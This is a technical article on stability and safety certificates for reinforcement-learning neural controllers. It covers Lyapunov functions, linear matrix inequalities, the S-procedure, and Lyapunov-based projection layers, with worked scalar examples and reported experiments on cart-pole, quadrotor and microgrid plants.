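# Stability and safety certificates for neural network controllers trained by reinforcement learning

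## Stability, certificates and why a high reward does not imply either

Control theory is the study of how to steer a physical system by measuring it and feeding the measurements back into its inputs. Engineers call the physical system the plant: a robot arm, a power grid, a car. At each time step $k$ the plant has a state $x(k)$, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and it receives a control input $u(k)$, such as a motor torque. The policy, or controller, is the function $\pi$ that maps the state to the input. Plant and policy running together, each feeding the other, form the closed loop:

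$$x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), \qquad u(k) = \pi(x(k)).$$

In reinforcement learning the policy is usually a neural network, and its weights $\theta$ come from trial and error. The designer writes a reward $r$ for each step, and the training algorithm looks for weights that make the expected return $J(\theta)$ large. The return is the sum of rewards along a trajectory, with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Policy-gradient methods run the current policy with some randomness in its actions, record what happens, and estimate the slope of the expected return from the recordings. In the basic form,

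$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u(k)\mid x(k))\; G(k)\Big],$$

where $G(k)$ is the discounted reward collected from step $k$ onwards. A step along this slope makes actions that preceded high returns more probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used variant, also limits how far one update can move the policy.

The formula contains an average over sampled trajectories of finite length. It has no term for whether the plant settles down or for states that the samples missed. More simulation narrows this gap without closing it. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) point out in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that random simulation can investigate stability but offers no formal guarantee. A certificate provides such a guarantee. It is a mathematical object whose checked properties prove,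 under stated assumptions, that the closed loop is stable or safe from every starting state in some set.

### What stability and safety mean

We take the target to be the origin and assume that the closed loop stays there once it arrives. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, give the standard definitions. The origin is stable if for every distance $\epsilon$ there is a distance $\delta$ such that every trajectory starting within $\delta$ of the origin stays within $\epsilon$ of it. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and trajectories that start close enough converge to it. Convergence alone is too weak a requirement, because a loop could meet it and still make a huge excursion from every nearby start before converging.

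Exponential stability adds a speed. In the form that *LILAD* (2025), a paper on learning stable models of dynamics, uses for discrete time, there must be constants $m > 1$ and $\alpha > 0$ with

$$\|x(k)\| \le m\,\|x(0)\|\,e^{-\alpha k} \quad \text{for all } k.$$

If this holds for every starting state, the stability is global. Few neural controllers achieve that on a real plant, so most results concern the region of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target.

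Safety means that no trajectory from the permitted starting states ever enters a forbidden region. The usual way to prove it is to find an invariant set, which is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside, that contains all the permitted starting states and no forbidden ones. Neither stability nor safety implies the other. A car's controller can be stable and still let the car clip the barrier before returning smoothly to the lane centre. A pendulum that swings forever within its limits is safe, although it never converges.

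The smallest plant on which all of this does some work has one number for its state:

$$x(k+1) = 1.2\,x(k) + u(k).$$

Without control, $x(k) = 1.2^k x(0)$, so the state grows by a fifth each step and is about 95 times its initial size after 25 steps. With $u = -0.8x$, the closed loop becomes $x(k+1) = 0.4\,x(k)$, and about 1 per cent of the initial deviation remains after five steps. The function $V(x) = x^2$ proves convergence without reference to trajectories, because each step reduces it from $x^2$ to $0.16x^2$, a fall of $0.84x^2$ at every state $x$.

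### How a well-rewarded policy can be unstable

Suppose that the designer of this scalar plant charges a cost of $x^2 + 10u^2$ per step (a cost is a negative reward), so that control effort is expensive, and discounts with $\gamma = 0.5$. For linear plants and quadratic costs, the problem known as the linear quadratic regulator, an exact formula gives the best possible policy, so learning error cannot be to blame for what follows. The formula yields $u \approx -0.144x$. That leaves the closed loop at $x(k+1) \approx 1.056\,x(k)$, which diverges. Some alternatives, with the total discounted cost from $x(0) = 1$:

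| Policy | Closed loop multiplies $x$ by | Discounted cost | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u = -0.144x$ (optimal) | 1.056 | 2.73 | no |
| $u = -0.21x$ | 0.99 | 2.83 | yes |
| $u = 0$ | 1.2 | 3.57 | no |
| $u = -0.8x$ | 0.4 | 8.04 | yes |

Doing nothing has a lower cost than the controller that stabilises the plant quickly. There is a stabilising policy within 4 per cent of the optimum, but the cost does not favour it.

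A change of variable explains the result. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) describes the standard equivalence between a discounted cost on the true state and an undiscounted cost on the damped state $\gamma^{k/2}x(k)$. For a linear plant $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$ with feedback $u = Kx$, a finite cost requires only that $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the largest eigenvalue magnitude of $A + BK$ be below 1, whereas stability requires the magnitude itself to be below 1. In the example, $0.707 \times 1.056 \approx 0.75$, so the cost is finite even though the state grows without bound.

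The optimal policy for the scalar plant becomes stable once the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.59. A discount factor close enough to 1 always gives a stable optimal policy, but raising it can first make a stable loop unstable. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a plant with two state variables whose optimal loop is stable for $\gamma$ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above that. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) shows that in continuous time, at most one solution of the discounted optimality equation gives a stable closed loop, and that solution exists only if the discounting is slow enough. A learner can therefore satisfy its training equation exactly and still have an unstable policy.

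Discount factors in practice are usually nearer 0.99 than 0.5, but the discount per second is what matters, and it depends on the control rate. At 500 control steps a second, a factor of 0.99 per step gives a penalty one second ahead less than 1 per cent of its full weight.

Discounting is only one cause of the failure. Song, Slotine and Pham (2022), in *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control*, trained policies with PPO at the same rate and discount factor, and trace the instabilities they found to two other causes. Their simulated task was to bring a two-dimensional peg to a chosen point on a surface and press with a chosen force. The surface's stiffness varied randomly between trials by a factor of up to 31, and its profile varied too. The cost function summed the position and force errors and a penalty on abrupt input changes. The peg could reach the goal in under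 2 seconds, but training episodes lasted 8 seconds and test runs 16 so that slow drift would have time to appear.

The learning curves converged without visible problems. Song and colleagues ran 8,000 test trajectories after every thousand training episodes and counted those that ended with an error above 0.4. Most of these oscillated, and a fair number drifted away from the goal. The share of trajectories that ended above 0.4 grew during training but stayed below half a per cent. With a stricter threshold of 0.2, the share rose from 0.06 per cent at episode 5,000 to 0.85 per cent at episode 9,000. A version of PPO with a stability constraint on the network had no trajectories that ended above 0.4, and its return was slightly better, at about −70 compared with −100.

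One of the two causes is that the expected return is an average over all the plants in the training distribution, while stability depends on the particular plant being controlled. Song and colleagues illustrate this with two continuous-time plants, $\dot{x} = -x + u$ and $\dot{x} = -x + 20u$. The first is stable under any policy whose slope is below 1, the second only under slopes below 0.05. A policy that does slightly better on most plants but destabilises a few can still have a higher average return. The other cause is the finite episode. If the closed loop's resting point is not the goal, a flexible enough network can still hold the state near the goal until the episode ends, collect the reward, and let the state drift afterwards. Long enough episodes would expose this, but they would take more computing time.

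The unconstrained policy's failures were no longer rare when the time constants and surface profile shifted by up to 50 per cent and the stiffness by up to 100 per cent. Most of its trajectories missed the required accuracy, with force errors as high as about 2.5. The constrained policy remained accurate, and its worst force errors, around 0.14, occurred in 8 of 8,000 trials.

These results come from one simulated task, which a plain linear feedback controller would have solved without oscillation or drift. Song and colleagues leave open how often the problem arises elsewhere, but one example is enough to show that a high reward does not guarantee stability. They quote Rudolf Kalman, who wrote in 1960 that engineers often assumed, "tacitly and incorrectly", that an optimal control system must be stable.

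### The Lyapunov argument

A proof of stability has to cover infinitely many starting states and an infinite future. Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to do this in about 1890 by looking at a single step. His method is to find a quantity, something like energy, that falls at every step from every state.

Write the closed loop as $x(k+1) = f_\pi(x(k))$ with $f_\pi$ continuous and $f_\pi(0) = 0$. Let $V$ be a continuous function on a region $D$ around the origin, with $V(0) = 0$, $V(x) > 0$ for every other $x$ in $D$, and

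$$V(f_\pi(x)) - V(x) < 0 \quad \text{for every } x \ne 0 \text{ in } D.$$

Such a $V$ is a Lyapunov function, and its existence implies that the origin is asymptotically stable. The proof below follows Bof and colleagues, with extra care to rule out a jump over the boundary of the set in question, since the state moves in jumps in discrete time.

We first prove that the origin is stable. Let $r$ be any radius small enough that the ball $\|x\| \le r$ lies in $D$. Since $f_\pi$ is continuous and keeps the origin fixed, there is a smaller radius $s$ such that one step from anywhere within $s$ lands within $r$. On the shell $s \le \|x\| \le r$, the function $V$ has a positive minimum $a$. Choose a level $b$ between 0 and $a$, and let $\Omega$ be the set of states in the ball with $V(x) \le b$. Every state in $\Omega$ lies within $s$, because $V$ is at least $a$ on the shell. One step from $\Omega$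 therefore lands within $r$, and since $V$ does not increase, it lands in $\Omega$ again, so $\Omega$ is invariant. As $V$ is continuous and zero at the origin, all states close enough to the origin belong to $\Omega$, and trajectories from them never go beyond $r$. Since $r$ can be arbitrarily small, the origin is stable.

We next show that every trajectory in $\Omega$ converges to the origin. Along a trajectory, the values $V(x(k))$ decrease and never fall below zero, so they approach some limit $c \ge 0$. If $c$ were positive, the trajectory would remain in the part of $\Omega$ where $V \ge c$, a closed and bounded set that excludes the origin. On that set the one-step decrease $V(x) - V(f_\pi(x))$ is continuous and positive, so it has a positive minimum $d$. Each step would then lower $V$ by at least $d$, making $V$ negative after finitely many steps, which is impossible. Hence $c = 0$,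 and $V$ can approach zero within $\Omega$ only if the state approaches the origin.

The same reasoning gives an explicit region of attraction. If $V$ is positive everywhere except at the origin, and the set where $V(x) \le c$ is bounded and lies inside the region where the decrease holds, then that set is invariant and every trajectory starting in it converges to the origin. If the set also contains no forbidden state, those trajectories are safe. A larger certified set is a stronger result, and much of the work in the field aims to enlarge it.

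For exponential stability, $V$ must have the size of a squared distance. If $c_1\|x\|^2 \le V(x) \le c_2\|x\|^2$ and each step lowers $V$ by at least $c_3\|x\|^2$, then $V$ shrinks by a factor of at least $1 - c_3/c_2$ per step, and

$$\|x(k)\| \le \sqrt{c_2/c_1}\;(1 - c_3/c_2)^{k/2}\,\|x(0)\|.$$

Conversely, an exponentially stable loop with smooth dynamics has a Lyapunov function near the origin. Bof and colleagues construct one by summing the squared distances from the origin over the next $N$ steps, with $N$ large enough. So if a search for a Lyapunov function fails on such a loop, either the family of functions was too small or the search method was inadequate. The theorem doesn't show how to choose the family, which is most of the difficulty for neural controllers.

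### Linear plants and matrix inequalities

For a linear plant with linear feedback the search is a solved problem, and nearly every method for neural policies borrows from the solution. Let the closed loop be $x(k+1) = (A + BK)x(k)$ and try $V(x) = x^\top P x$, where $P$ is a symmetric matrix. One step changes $V$ by

$$x^\top\big[(A+BK)^\top P (A+BK) - P\big]x.$$

A symmetric matrix $M$ is negative definite, written $M \prec 0$, if $x^\top M x < 0$ for every nonzero $x$, and positive definite, $M \succ 0$, if the sign is the other way. So $V$ is a Lyapunov function exactly when

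$$P \succ 0, \qquad (A+BK)^\top P (A+BK) - P \prec 0.$$

For linear loops this test misses nothing: a suitable $P$ exists if and only if the loop is asymptotically stable.

When the gain $K$ is known, the condition is linear in the unknown $P$, so it is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). An LMI requires a matrix of the form $F_0 + \sum_i y_i F_i$ to be positive or negative definite, or semidefinite if the inequality need not be strict, where the symmetric matrices $F_i$ are known and the numbers $y_i$ are unknown. The solutions of an LMI form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. Minimising a linear function subject to an LMI is a semidefinite program (SDP). Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues trace how control theorists learned to solve these problems in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (1994). In the 1940s Soviet engineers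 solved small cases by hand. By the early 1980s researchers had recognised that a computer could search for a Lyapunov function by convex optimisation, and in 1988 Yurii Nesterov and Arkadii Nemirovskii developed interior-point methods that made the computation fast.

Finding the gain and the certificate together is harder, because the condition then contains products of the unknowns $P$ and $K$, and convexity is gone. A change of variables restores it. Set $S = P^{-1}$ and multiply the inequality by $S$ on both sides, which preserves its sign. With the new unknown $L = KS$, so that $(A+BK)S = AS + BL$, the condition reads

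$$S - (AS+BL)^\top S^{-1}(AS+BL) \succ 0.$$

The inverse in the middle is the last obstacle. A standard identity, the Schur complement, removes it by moving to a matrix of twice the size:

$$\begin{bmatrix} S & (AS+BL)^\top \\ AS+BL & S \end{bmatrix} \succ 0.$$

This is an LMI in $S$ and $L$, so an SDP solver can find both, and the gain is $K = LS^{-1}$. The reformulation is equivalent to the original condition because $S$ is invertible, so each pair $(S, L)$ corresponds to exactly one pair $(P, K)$. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (Caverly and Forbes, 2019) collects many such reformulations and distinguishes the equivalent ones from those that only imply the original condition. For the scalar plant, with $A = 1.2$ and $B = 1$, the LMI reduces to $|1.2 + L/S| < 1$, which holds for every gain between −2.2 and −0.2. These are exactly the gains that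 stabilise the plant, and they include −0.8.

Outside such well-behaved cases, a test may prove stability when it succeeds but leave the question open when it fails. Control theorists call the resulting loss conservatism. The discounted problem above is an example. The optimal cost as a function of the starting state is a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function, but for the two-variable plant of de Brusse and colleagues, it decreases along the true closed loop only for discount factors of 0.97 and above. Their relaxed test certifies the loop from 0.30 upwards. The loop is actually stable everywhere above 0.12, so the cost function fails to certify a stable loop for discount factors between 0.12 and 0.97.

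### The S-procedure

One more tool carries the linear theory over to nonlinear policies. Often the engineer knows only that some signals obey certain quadratic inequalities, and wants to conclude that another quadratic inequality follows. Let $\sigma_0, \sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$ be quadratic functions of a vector $z$. The S-procedure is the observation that if there are multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ with

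$$\sigma_0(z) - \sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\,\sigma_i(z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } z,$$

then $\sigma_0(z) \ge 0$ whenever all the $\sigma_i(z)$ are nonnegative. The reason takes one line: at such a $z$ the sum is nonnegative, and $\sigma_0(z)$ is at least as large. The search for the multipliers is an LMI. With one constraint that some $z$ satisfies strictly, the method loses nothing; with several it can miss implications that are true.

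The scalar plant shows how this works. Suppose that the policy is some unknown function and the engineer knows only that its output always lies between $-0.6x$ and $-x$. In quadratic form, $\sigma_1 = -(u + 0.6x)(u + x) \ge 0$. The goal is that $V = x^2$ should fall, meaning $\sigma_0 = x^2 - (1.2x + u)^2 > 0$ for $x \ne 0$. Take $\lambda = 1.5$. The terms in $xu$ cancel and

$$\sigma_0 - 1.5\,\sigma_1 = 0.5u^2 + 0.46x^2,$$

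which is positive for every nonzero $x$. One multiplier has proved stability for every policy in the wedge, however crooked, and even for one that changes from step to step. Yin and colleagues apply the same device inside a neural network, with a wedge and a multiplier for each neuron's activation function.

### Two meanings of "data-driven"

In the literature, "data-driven" can describe a controller or a certificate. A controller is data-driven if its parameters come from recorded or simulated trajectories, as with PPO. A certificate is data-driven if its proof relies on data, either because the Lyapunov function was fitted to sampled states or because the plant model came from measurements. One can be data-driven without the other. Yin and colleagues, for example, certify trained networks against plant models written down in advance, so only the controller is data-driven. Conversely, one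 could fit a Lyapunov function to samples from a plant under a hand-designed controller.

Using data to train a controller carries a different risk from using it to compute a certificate. A controller learned from poor data performs badly, and a sound certificate for it will either not exist or cover only a small region. A certificate computed from data can itself be wrong. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) describes learned certificates as "data-driven proofs", but the Lyapunov theorem requires the Lyapunov function to decrease at every state in the region, and a finite sample checks only finitely many states. The proof must also cover the states in between, through exhaustive verification or a bound on how fast the functions can change. If the plant model is an estimate, the proof also needs a bound on the model's error.

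### Five places for the guarantee

Researchers have attached guarantees of this kind to learned policies in five places.

- On each action: the network proposes an input, and a small optimisation problem replaces it with the nearest input that a known certificate allows.
- On the finished network: training runs without restriction, and an SDP then tries to prove that the resulting closed loop is stable.
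- On each training step: every update of the weights must end inside a set for which a proof already exists.
- In the architecture: the network has a form in which every choice of weights gives a stable loop.
- In a second network: it learns the Lyapunov function or safe set alongside the policy, and a verifier checks the result afterwards.

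## Correcting each action so that a known Lyapunov function decreases

The Lyapunov proof assumes only that every input the policy applies makes $V$ fall by enough, regardless of how the policy chose it. An engineer who already has a valid Lyapunov function can therefore check each input before it reaches the plant, and change any that would let $V$ rise, or fall too slowly, without analysing the network. The guarantee then holds even while the network is only partly trained or is exploring at random.

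The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto named it in *Lyapunov-Constrained Action Sets for Reinforcement Learning* (2001) and proved its guarantee in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Let $T$ be a set of goal states and $V$ a function that is positive outside $T$. If every action available outside $T$ either leads into $T$ or lowers $V$ by at least a fixed amount $\Delta$, the system reaches $T$ from state $x$ in at most $\lceil V(x)/\Delta \rceil$ steps. If it took longer, $V$ would fall to zero or below outside $T$, where it must be positive. The guarantee holds for any learning algorithm that chooses among these actions.

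Their main test was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the controller has to swing it back and forth. The pendulum needs a certain mechanical energy to swing upright, and $V$ is the shortfall. Once a second, the learning agent chose between two hand-designed control laws that always add energy. Over 25 runs of 20,000 trials, it brought the pendulum upright every time, and its slowest trial took 35.2 seconds. Another agent chose between constant torques and a linear regulator, with no constraint on energy. It took 317 seconds on average in its first ten learning trials, and about 12 per cent of those trials ran out of time.

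By the end of training, the unconstrained agent was faster, taking 18.7 seconds against the constrained agent's 21.0. Part of that advantage came from a looser definition of the task, but two agents with the constrained agent's energy target and a freer choice of torque were also faster than it, at 19.5 and 19.8 seconds. The motor adds energy at a rate equal to torque times angular velocity, so it can add very little near a turning point. The quickest strategy is to brake before the turning point, losing some energy but spending more of the time moving fast. The constrained agent cannot brake this way because it must add energy at every step.

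### From a robust linear design to a set of allowed inputs

Perkins and Barto had to design the Lyapunov function and the control laws by hand for each task. Robust control, which designs controllers for a set of possible plants or disturbances, can compute a Lyapunov function automatically for many plants. But the accompanying controller is usually linear and has to withstand the worst disturbance in the set, so it often performs poorly in ordinary conditions. *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) keeps the Lyapunov function from such a design but replaces the linear controller with a neural network, which can take any action that makes the function decrease.

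They work in continuous time, where the requirement is

$$\dot V(x) \le -\alpha V(x)$$

for a chosen rate $\alpha > 0$. It integrates to $V(x(t)) \le V(x(0))\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which gives exponential stability when $V = x^\top P x$. Their main plant model is the norm-bounded linear differential inclusion:

$$\dot x = Ax + Bu + Gw, \qquad \|w\| \le \|Cx + Du\|.$$

The engineer knows the matrices. The disturbance $w$ is unknown and may depend on $x$ and $u$ in any way that satisfies the bound. The model can therefore also describe a nonlinear plant, which the engineer linearises, letting $w$ stand for the linearisation error.

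The design starts from a linear controller $u = Kx$. The function $V$ must fall at rate $\alpha$ for every $w$ that satisfies $\|w\|^2 \le \|(C+DK)x\|^2$. By the S-procedure, it is enough to find a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ with

$$\dot V + \alpha V + \lambda\big(\|(C+DK)x\|^2 - \|w\|^2\big) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } x, w.$$

The change of variables from the linear case, $S = P^{-1}$ and $L = KS$, together with $\mu = 1/\lambda$ and Schur complements, turns this into an LMI:

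$$\begin{bmatrix} AS + SA^\top + BL + L^\top B^\top + \mu GG^\top + \alpha S & SC^\top + L^\top D^\top \\ CS + DL & -\mu I \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0, \qquad S \succ 0,\; \mu > 0.$$

An SDP solver finds the solution that minimises a quadratic-cost expression, which gives $P = S^{-1}$ and $K = LS^{-1}$. The resulting controller is called robust LQR (linear quadratic regulator).

At a fixed state $x$ we can now ask which inputs are acceptable, whether or not they come from a linear rule. The worst disturbance points along $G^\top P x$ and has the largest norm that the bound allows. Substituting it gives the set $\mathcal{C}(x)$ of all inputs $u$ with

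$$2x^\top P(Ax + Bu) + 2\,\|G^\top P x\|\,\|Cx + Du\| \le -\alpha\, x^\top P x.$$

This set is convex, because the left side is a linear function of $u$ plus a nonnegative multiple of a norm. It is never empty, because the LMI guarantees that $Kx$ belongs to $\mathcal{C}(x)$ at every $x$. Each proposed input therefore has exactly one nearest point in the set. Projection onto a convex set does not increase the distance to any point of the set, so the corrected input is never further from $Kx$ than the network's proposal was, and the layer cannot turn a moderate proposal into an extreme input.

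### The projection as a network layer

The policy of Donti and colleagues computes a proposal $\hat u$ with an ordinary network and outputs the nearest point of $\mathcal{C}(x)$. When $D = 0$, so that the size of the disturbance does not depend on the input, the set is a half-space $\eta^\top u \le \zeta$ with

$$\eta = 2B^\top P x, \qquad \zeta = -x^\top(2PA + \alpha P)x - 2\,\|G^\top P x\|\,\|Cx\|,$$

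and the projection has a closed form with a single rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) = \max(s, 0)$:

$$u = \hat u - \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\eta^\top \hat u - \zeta}{\eta^\top \eta}\right)\eta.$$

If $\eta = 0$, the input has no effect on $\dot V$ at that state. The inequality then becomes $0 \le \zeta$, which holds because the set is not empty, so no correction is needed.

For the scalar plant $\dot x = x + u + w$ with $|w| \le 0.5|x|$, $V = x^2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the derivative satisfies $\dot V = 2x(x + u + w) \le 3x^2 + 2xu$. This bound is at most $-x^2$ when $xu \le -2x^2$, which means $u \le -2x$ for positive $x$. At $x = 1$, $\eta = 2$ and $\zeta = -4$. For a proposal of $-1.5$, the ReLU equals $0.25$ and the corrected input is $-1.5 - 0.25 \times 2 = -2$. A proposal of $-3$ makes the ReLU's argument negative, so the proposal passes unchanged.

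For this plant the LMI has a solution exactly when $K \le -2$, the same threshold. A linear controller has one slope, whereas the network can behave like $-2x$ in one region and $-5x$ in another, or switch abruptly between them. Some of the excluded inputs would have been harmless, because any linear gain below $-1.5$ stabilises the plant against every allowed disturbance. Gains between $-2$ and $-1.5$ fail only because they make the plant converge too slowly for the chosen $\alpha$.

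When $D \neq 0$, a larger input can also permit a larger disturbance. The set $\mathcal{C}(x)$ then has a curved boundary, and its description is a second-order cone constraint: the length of one vector that is affine in $u$ must not exceed a scalar that is also affine in $u$. Stack the vector and the scalar into $Hu + h$, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the cone of all stacked vectors whose last entry is at least the length of the rest. There is no general closed form for the projection, so the layer repeats the update

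$$\mu \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{F}}\big(\mu - \rho\,(HH^\top \mu + H\hat u + h)\big)$$

until $\mu$ stops changing, and then outputs $u = \hat u + H^\top \mu$. Here $\mu$ is a vector of dual variables (not the scalar in the LMI), $\Pi_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the projection onto the cone, which does have a closed form, and $\rho$ is a step size. Donti and colleagues add a momentum term for speed.

Training needs the derivative of the output with respect to the proposal. Automatic differentiation could retrace all the iterations, but this is slow and takes a lot of memory. Implicit differentiation needs only the end point. At the solution $\mu^*$ the update changes nothing, so $\mu^*$ equals the right side of the update evaluated at $\mu^*$. Differentiating both sides of that equation gives

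$$(I - M + \rho M H H^\top)\, d\mu^* = -\rho M H\, d\hat u,$$

where $M$ is the Jacobian of $\Pi_{\mathcal{F}}$ at the solution. One linear solve gives the derivative, however many iterations the forward pass took. A layer of this kind, which outputs the solution of an optimisation problem and supplies its derivative, is a differentiable optimisation layer.

The same construction covers other descriptions of uncertainty. If the matrices $(A, B)$ can vary over time anywhere between finitely many extreme values, each extreme value restricts the input to a half-space, and the layer solves a quadratic program. If the disturbance is an arbitrary signal of finite energy, convergence may not be achievable. The layer instead limits how much the disturbance can increase the cost, which is called an $H_\infty$ bound, and the allowed inputs form an ellipsoid. A layer can also enforce limits on the state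 by using a barrier function in place of $V$.

### Experiments on five plants

Donti and colleagues tested the layer in simulation. Two of their plants are synthetic, with random matrices, five state variables and three inputs. The others are a cart that balances a pole, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, and a small power grid with a diesel generator, a storage device and a solar inverter. They trained the projected network in two ways, with PPO and with a planner that has access to the true dynamics. The baselines were:

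- ordinary LQR, PPO and the planner, all without the layer;
- robust LQR, which supplies the $P$ for the layer;
- robust model predictive control (MPC), which solves a new LMI at each state it visits;
- robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a policy against a learned opponent but proves nothing.

Each cell below gives the average quadratic cost over 50 episodes, first under ordinary disturbances and then under attack. The attacker is a second network, optimised separately against each policy to raise this cost as much as possible with disturbances within the bound. "Unstable" means the cost was orders of magnitude larger than for other methods.

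| Policy | Synthetic, $D=0$ | Synthetic, $D\neq0$ | Cart-pole | Quadrotor | Microgrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 373 / unstable | 278 / unstable | 36.3 / unstable | 5.4 / unstable | 4.59 / unstable |
| Planner | 16 / unstable | 15 / unstable | 3.6 / unstable | 2.5 / 545.7 | 0.60 / unstable |
| PPO | 21 / unstable | 82 / unstable | 7.2 / 172.1 | 7.7 / 137.6 | 0.61 / unstable |
| RARL | 27 / unstable | 147 / unstable | 8.3 / 41.2 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 0.67 / 2.17 |
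| Robust LQR | 253 / 1009 | 199 / 1900 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 0.73 / 0.99 |
| Robust MPC | 253 / 873 | 199 / 1667 | 10.2 / 47.8 | 13.8 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.92 |
| Projected planner | 69 / 1111 | 69 / 1855 | 9.7 / 50.0 | 11.0 / 25.7 | 0.61 / 7.68 |
| Projected PPO | 33 / 2321 | 80 / 1669 | 8.4 / 16.3 | 8.3 / 26.5 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

Under ordinary disturbances, both projected policies had a lower cost than robust LQR on all five plants. The projected planner often had a much higher cost than the same network without the layer (11.0 against 2.5 on the quadrotor), while for PPO the difference was mostly small. Under attack, the projected policies stayed stable on every plant and at every training checkpoint, whereas the unprojected ones became unstable very early in training. Robust MPC also has a proof, and Donti and colleagues attribute its one failure to numerical problems.

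The projected policies that stayed stable under attack did not always have a low cost. In five of the ten comparisons with robust LQR, the projected policy had the higher cost. The gap was clearest on the microgrid, where the projected policies had costs of 7.68 and 8.91, compared with 0.99 for robust LQR and 2.17 for RARL. This does not contradict the theorem, because the certificate bounds $V$, and so the state, but not the cost, which also depends on the inputs. The networks were trained only on ordinary disturbances, and the layer leaves their actions unchanged as long as $V$ falls fast enough. Lowering the worst-case cost would probably require training against the attacker as well.

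Results on two further plants were mixed. On the plant with time-varying matrices, projected PPO had a cost of 16.1 under attack, compared with 43.3 for robust LQR, and unprojected PPO was unstable. On the plant with finite-energy disturbances, no policy became unstable. PPO's cost under attack was 143 without the projection layer and 158 with it, so the layer provided a proof but made performance slightly worse.

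The extra computation depends on the type of projection. On the quadrotor, where one ReLU is enough to compute the projection, 50 parallel test episodes took 1.30 seconds with the layer and 1.19 without. On the cart-pole, which needs the cone solver, they took 13.4 seconds with the layer and 0.84 without, and the layer increased PPO training time from about 1.5 hours to 11.5. Robust MPC took 647 seconds for the same cart-pole test.

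### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee holds only if the disturbance bound is valid. For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, Donti and colleagues fitted the bound on the linearisation error numerically, on a grid with 50 points per variable. The grid covered a box around the states that ordinary LQR had visited from 50 starting points. They concede that the result may be slightly inexact, since they did not check the error between grid points. The cart-pole bound also assumes inputs between −10 and 10, a limit that the projection does not enforce. Bounding every entry of the plant's Jacobian over the box would be rigorous, but the problem can grow exponentially and the bounds may be loose. The proof also assumes continuous time, while a digital controller holds each input fixed between samples.

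Actuator limits can conflict with $\mathcal{C}(x)$. If the motor in the scalar example can only deliver inputs between −1 and 1, no available input satisfies $u \le -2x$ once $x$ exceeds 0.5. The guarantee then holds only for starting states from which the loop never needs an input outside this range. *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) uses the projection layer to enforce the actuator limits. It computes the projection in closed form when each input has its own range, and with a numerical solver for general polyhedra. The layer does not enforce the decrease of the Lyapunov function, which a second network has to learn.

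The layer also needs the full state, because $\eta$ and $\zeta$ depend on it. If the true state in the scalar example is 1 but a sensor reads 0.7, the layer accepts an input of $-1.4$. Under the worst disturbance, $\dot V = 3 - 2.8 = 0.2$, so $V$ rises. With a reading of 0.8, $V$ still falls, but more slowly than required. The margin in $\alpha$ absorbs some measurement error, but the theorem does not account for that error.

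The fixed quadratic $V$ is probably the most consequential assumption. As the braking pendulum showed, a trajectory can converge to the target without $V$ decreasing throughout, and the layer rules out all such trajectories. In the workshop paper *Non-Linear $H_\infty$ Robustness Guarantees for Neural Network Policies*, Urieli (2024) objects that the method of Donti and colleagues assumes linear, time-invariant dynamics, which restricts the allowed actions and may leave nonlinear plants unstable. This is partly right. The disturbance term does admit nonlinear plants if the bound is valid, but the model treats every nonlinear effect as a worst-case disturbance, so an input that relies on a known nonlinearity to bring the state back can fall outside the allowed set. Urieli proposes computing the set from a polynomial model of the plant, with an adjustable trade-off between robustness and average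 performance, but had not finished the experiments when the abstract appeared.

However, a quadratic Lyapunov function can be valid far beyond the region where its linear controller works. In *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, Pauli and Barreau (2026) simulated a plant with a destabilising cubic term. LQR brought the state to the target from only 8 of 24 starting points. Using the quadratic Lyapunov function from the same LQR design, they then applied the smallest input at each state that made the function fall at a chosen rate. This is equivalent to projecting a proposal of zero, without a disturbance term. The loop converged from all 24 points, but the method requires exact knowledge of the cubic term. On a second plant, the Van der Pol oscillator, the method also converged from every starting point but produced inputs as large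 as 7,113, compared with 17 for LQR. This is probably because it divides by $\eta^\top\eta$, which is small at states where the input hardly affects $V$. If $P$ and $K$ come from the same LMI, as in the work of Donti and colleagues, $Kx$ is always an allowed input and these spikes do not occur.

### Gradients lost at the boundary

When the correction is active, changes in the proposal can have no effect on the output. In the scalar example at $x = 1$, every proposal above $-2$ gives exactly $-2$, so the derivative is zero and the network learns nothing from that state. For a half-space and several inputs, the Jacobian of an active projection is

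$$I - \frac{\eta\eta^\top}{\eta^\top\eta},$$

which removes the direction along $\eta$ and leaves the rest. A plant with three inputs keeps two directions to learn in, but one with a single input keeps none. Several half-spaces together can pin the action to a corner, and then the whole gradient vanishes.

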